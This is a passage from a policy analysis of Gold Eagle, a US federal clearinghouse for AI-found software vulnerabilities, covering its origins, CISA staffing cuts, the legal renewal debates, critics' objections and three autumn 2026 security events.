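The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, published before any of these models existed, recommended a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related threats. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that manages vulnerability reports for its clients, wrote on the day of the signing that the clearinghouse "mirrors" this recommendation, according to FedScoop. In March 2026 Trump published a cyber strategy that called for "unprecedented coordination" between government and business. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary issued with the order, presents the order as the next step after both documents. The title of the July announcement also used the word "unprecedented".

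These plans show that officials would probably have built something for sharing information about AI threats even without Mythos Preview, but they do not explain why it took the form of Gold Eagle. A centre for threat data tells its members what attackers are doing, whereas Gold Eagle divides up the search for flaws, sorts the results and helps with repairs, tasks that had become difficult by the spring of 2026. The draft order came ten months after the Action Plan, and agencies then had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse.

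Trouble in the CVE programme is another possible explanation for the clearinghouse. American Banker reports that speakers at a security conference in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, called the programme "weirdly fragile" and blamed old infrastructure and funding disputes as well as AI. The government might have wanted a second system if it feared losing its national list of flaws. But Trump did not ask the clearinghouse to number vulnerabilities or keep a public catalogue, so it would be a poor replacement. The rise in AI findings was also one of the programme's problems, so this explanation still depends partly on AI.

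Cuts at CISA best explain why the government created Gold Eagle as a separate clearinghouse, which AI alone does not explain. The Trump administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, which sees the Treasury as filling the gap. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already made CISA responsible for making people aware of vulnerabilities, and that the government should rebuild the agency instead of creating a substitute. The cuts did not produce more flaws or make banks afraid of Mythos Preview, but if CISA had kept its staff and industry partnerships, the same fears might have led Trump to expand an existing programme there instead.

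## July to December 2026: how Gold Eagle has worked and what critics say

A month after the launch, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly than the White House had. The White House had announced a clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning, rank flaws and "ultimately ensure the security of our nation's software and networks". According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA called it "a software capability" in a fact sheet dated 14 August, and said it takes in AI-enabled vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates.

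### How CISA describes the system

Gold Eagle does the first round of triage, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, which is still CISA's main tool for that work. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) quotes CISA's advice to continue using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". The researcher who found one flaw in the invented image library would therefore probably still report it through VINCE. Gold Eagle seems to be meant for an organisation whose AI model has flagged 500 possible flaws in a week.

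A spokesman for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute gave a slightly different account, saying that VINCE itself would take in reports on this scale and sort them with AI. The difference may not matter to people who send reports if the same software sorts them either way. CISA also stressed that Gold Eagle supplements private work on vulnerabilities rather than replacing it.

Wiley Rein's lawyers say the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department jointly manage the clearinghouse, but journalists reported in July that the Treasury was running it day to day. The lawyers add that Gold Eagle should get validated information to software vendors, operators and federal agencies faster.

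"We're not going to be able to secure everything, everywhere, all at once," CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in early August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). He called for "ruthless prioritization" of what matters most to public health and safety, national security and the economy. Wiley Rein's lawyers took this as a comment on the flood of flaws AI was finding. But Andersen used nearly the same words at another Las Vegas event that week to describe how CISA was spending its staff's time after losing so many people, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Those losses would have forced CISA to prioritize even if AI had found no flaws.

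Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the same conference that AI models don't necessarily create new problems but "bring latent problems to the surface". He said the government wanted the technology to reach defenders quickly and widely, although there were security concerns. IANS's account of the two men's remarks doesn't mention Gold Eagle.

### Who takes part, and the missing figures

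Two days after the launch, WaterISAC, which shares threat information among American water and wastewater utilities, said it was involved in Gold Eagle and would pass on useful findings to its members. Members could also apply to join Gold Eagle directly, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). If the invented water utility belonged to WaterISAC, it might hear about the image flaw without joining Gold Eagle.

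In September the Federal Transit Administration urged public transport agencies to look at the scheme, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026). Another law firm, K&L Gates, inferred from the Treasury's public statements that the scheme would initially focus on financial institutions (*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). None of this shows how many organisations have joined.

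Neither the White House nor CISA appears to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many patches it has helped produce. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, asked for such figures soon after the launch. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she recommends measuring what share of flaws are repaired, how long patches take and how often flaws recur, both before and after the clearinghouse starts work, because otherwise, she writes, nobody will know whether it helped.

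The number of known patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose more than sixfold between May and November, but the total doesn't show how many of them would have been made without a federal clearinghouse. Gold Eagle opened in that period, but so did the industry services Athena and Akrites and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, and maintainers had five more months to work through their queues.

### The 2015 act after 30 September

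Congress renewed the 2015 information-sharing act before it was due to expire on 30 September, but a temporary government funding bill extended it only to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House approved the bill at the start of September, after the Senate had passed it (The IT Nerd (2026), *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Companies that report flaws to Gold Eagle therefore kept their legal protection through the autumn. A year earlier, the act had lapsed during a government shutdown.

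A long renewal has bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accused him of confusing the act with CISA, an agency with the same initials that Paul criticises for its past efforts to influence content moderation.

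In early November about three dozen business groups, including associations of infrastructure operators, cited threats from AI when they asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years (Geller (2026), *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They wanted lawmakers to include the renewal in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December, three days before the law was due to expire, the House introduced another temporary funding bill, which would extend the law again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak (2026), *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension,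 to lead the committee. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, has seen less effect from the uncertainty than the White House's warning at the launch suggested. He told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. That could still hurt Gold Eagle, which needs companies that have never given the government a list of their own flaws. A company that began considering this in November had a guarantee of only a few weeks.

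Even a ten-year renewal would leave some legal questions open. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise companies to check whether the act covers everything they would do through Gold Eagle, and suggest that the terms of participation could fill any gaps. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, wants Congress to protect companies from other legal consequences when they report their own flaws. He says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet. Early reports of those flaws would also be the most useful.

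### Scanning by people outside the scheme

Legal protection may persuade more companies to join, but Gold Eagle has no control over those that stay out. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive. She expects researchers around the world to keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers.

In the earlier example, five teams can each scan 20 of 100 open-source packages a month, and about 33 packages go unscanned if every team chooses at random. If three of the teams join Gold Eagle and divide 60 packages among themselves, while the other two still choose at random, about 26 go unscanned. Partial membership would therefore bring only a modest improvement in this example.

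The members can do better if they can predict what the outsiders will scan. If both outside teams always choose the 20 best-known packages, the members can skip those and scan 60 of the other 80. That leaves only 20 packages unscanned, compared with 80 if all five teams had chosen the best-known ones. Gold Eagle could therefore be useful without recruiting everyone, as long as it directs its members to neglected software.

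Moussouris sees two realistic gains. Members may waste less computing power scanning the same targets, and the government could coordinate scanning by its own agencies. Coordinating the agencies should be easier, because the president can give them orders.

The AI companies have kept changing who can use their models for security work. Since July, OpenAI has added GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (security workers call defenders the blue team and authorised attackers the red team). Anthropic introduced verification tiers in October. The executive order doesn't require anyone with this access to tell Gold Eagle what they are scanning.

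### Private services and a smaller CISA

Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor argues that the clearinghouse is unnecessary. "The private sector is doing a great job here," he told Cybersecurity Dive. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned the need for a separate body when the government could put more money and staff into existing ones. Moussouris pointed out that Gold Eagle partly overlaps with Athena, Akrites and Lightwell, so it may add to the duplication it is supposed to reduce. States have also begun to act. On 10 August California announced a programme to find flaws and strengthen defences in state systems and critical infrastructure, according to lawyers at Wiley Rein.

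The main weakness in Stamos's argument is that Lightwell and Athena help their own customers first, and the hypothetical hospital is a customer of neither. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could "level the playing field" for local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves. Gold Eagle hasn't published evidence that it reaches those operators.

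Stamos does see a role for government, but he wants a rebuilt CISA to fill it. The agency was poorly prepared to take on more work when Trump signed the order. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and was not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos Preview. An industry source told Axios that companies had more trouble knowing whom to contact at CISA with threat information.

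Rebuilding has been slow. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised in June to refill about 600 jobs. By September, CISA had hired about 250 people who were still waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Even if they all count towards the 600, they will fill fewer than half of the jobs. In October, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's vulnerability response, was preparing to leave after nearly six years there, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

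These figures suggest that CISA could not have built a clearinghouse alone by July. But putting the Treasury in charge did not avoid the shortage, because CISA still helps run Gold Eagle and needs many of the same specialists for its other work. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds details to only some of the vulnerabilities in its database. He blamed both on smaller budgets and staffs. If these older services decline, the technician at the invented hospital may be no better informed, even if Gold Eagle sorts reports well.

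### The Treasury as leader

Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive also doubted that the Treasury knew enough to manage a clearinghouse. Moussouris said that coordinating repairs "succeeds or fails on trust", and that researchers and vendors have built that trust with CERT/CC over decades. She said the Treasury has neither that trust nor any history of doing this work.

The division of labour partly addresses her criticism, because a researcher who sends a report through VINCE still deals with CERT/CC and may never speak to anyone at the Treasury. The Treasury also has close ties with the banks.

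However, those ties could discourage banks from reporting flaws. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury, so a national bank that reports serious flaws to Gold Eagle is giving them to a scheme led by its supervisor's parent department. The 2015 act limits how regulators can use such reports, so its short renewals matter especially to banks.

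### Enough people to check the reports

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more analysts, she said, reports could wait weeks or months before anyone read them.

According to Anthropic, outside firms reviewed about 190 of its findings a week between May and November, and roughly 28,000 were still waiting. At that rate, the firms would need nearly three years to review the rest, even if Anthropic's models found nothing more. Gold Eagle could face a similar backlog if just one company like Anthropic sent it everything its models flagged.

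The government's answer is automation. CISA has advised organisations to "automate prioritization wherever possible", and Gold Eagle is supposed to merge and validate reports before analysts see them. Software can do this fairly well for memory flaws, but less well for login flaws because they don't cause a crash. Moussouris writes that checking and fixing are "still largely human work".

Even if false reports are no longer a serious problem, as Dan Lorenc of Chainguard believes, analysts still have to find the right vendor for each real flaw, agree on a disclosure date and answer questions.

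The clearinghouse may avoid being overwhelmed with reports because few people use it. Lorenc doubts that anyone will see it as the first place to report a flaw. Most people who find flaws go to the vendor or maintainer, and he expects them to use Gold Eagle when a problem "needs national coordination". That smaller number of reports would suit CERT/CC's size much better, but the clearinghouse would then receive only a small share of all flaws.

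### A store of unpatched flaws

A central collection of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for criminals and foreign governments. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot" that could save an attacker from having to break into more than a thousand separate projects and companies. She also points out that CISA, one of the agencies involved, left keys to Amazon cloud services in a public code repository for six months.

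VINCE stored details of unpatched flaws before Gold Eagle existed, so the risk of a break-in is not new, but it grows with the number of reports and how long they are stored. If 100 real flaws arrive each week, the store holds about 1,290 at a time if each takes 90 days to patch, or about 430 if each takes 30 days. Faster patching would make a break-in less damaging, while a backlog at CERT/CC would make it worse. Gold Eagle could also delete the details of flaws after passing them on, or keep only what it needs to recognise duplicates, but the government has not explained what it does.

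Moussouris recommends strict control over who can see the reports and a plan for what to do after a breach. For Gold Eagle, such a plan would have to include telling every affected vendor at once, because an attacker who copied the reports could start exploiting any of the flaws.

### Ranking flaws and spreading news of patches

The same experts were more hopeful about what Gold Eagle could do after someone finds and checks a flaw. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a vulnerability and "what action they can take" is a very important role for the government.

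The government's knowledge of attackers' plans could also help it rank flaws. Andersen described the need for ranking in September, saying that many infrastructure operators feared they would "get crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities".

Moussouris warns that no single ranking can suit every organisation. CISA's June directive on patching uses four criteria, and she thinks two or three of them depend on the organisation applying them. A hospital that opens thousands of outside images a week should patch the image flaw quickly, but a water utility whose display shows only its own diagrams can reasonably wait for its autumn shutdown. A central body can still tell both that attackers have begun using the flaw and let each decide what that means for its own systems.

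Gold Eagle could also help with older software by telling others about the patches that users sometimes write for versions the original developers no longer support. A government announcement could alert a bank whose scanner misses a flaw because the flaw has no CVE number.

Moussouris thinks all of this depends on what happens inside the organisations that receive the reports. She compares a disclosure programme without a process for fixing flaws to "an organism without a digestive system". She wants governments to consider making commercial vendors legally liable for insecure software and paying the maintainers who fix open-source code. Gold Eagle can do neither under the executive order. She also wants Gold Eagle to start with a small set of important software and add more as its capacity grows, because no single organisation can cover all critical infrastructure and every key open-source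 package.

### The PHP flaws, October

Three events in the autumn tested parts of the reasoning behind Gold Eagle. The first began on 21 October, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

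Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before people installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, TechTarget reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

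CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday 29 October to fix the flaws, which could let attackers take over government web servers without a password. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*.

The episode supports the claim that AI can help people find critical flaws in some of the most widely used software. It is weaker evidence of the danger from attackers, because they may have been slower than people feared, or the emergency fixes and the restrictions on large websites may have prevented mass attacks. There is no public sign that Gold Eagle took part, although warning thousands of website operators about an urgent patch is close to the role Lorenc recommended for it.

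### The breach at the Treasury, November

In late November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects information on money laundering, took some of its systems offline after an unauthorised user got into part of them. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. Bracken discusses the Treasury breach alongside a worldwide rise in AI-powered attacks but gives no evidence that this intruder used AI, so the breach should not count as an example of what officials had feared in April.

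Bracken does not mention Gold Eagle either, and no public evidence suggests that the intruder reached the reports in VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon's institute runs. The breach still strengthens the objection to storing reports of flaws centrally, because it happened in the department that leads the scheme. At a House hearing on 1 December, Representative Maxine Waters partly blamed the administration's removal of safeguards and said Congress would stop turning "a blind eye to cyber threats" when Democrats take over in January.

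### The cryptography statement, December

AI played the largest part in the third event. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

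Officials had begun to respond three days earlier, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

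There is no public sign that the companies' warning went through Gold Eagle, and the problem would fit its procedures badly. The maintainers of the invented image library can fix their flaw with one line that checks a size. But when the weakness is in an encryption algorithm, the code may be flawless, and every program that uses the algorithm has to switch to another. Two computers can communicate using the new algorithm only if both support it, so vendors and operators have to plan the switch together. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

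Gold Eagle could still help by finding out which hospitals and utilities use the weakened algorithms and which suppliers have replacements ready. To do that, it would first need to learn which algorithms are weakened, and the secret becomes harder to keep as more people know it.
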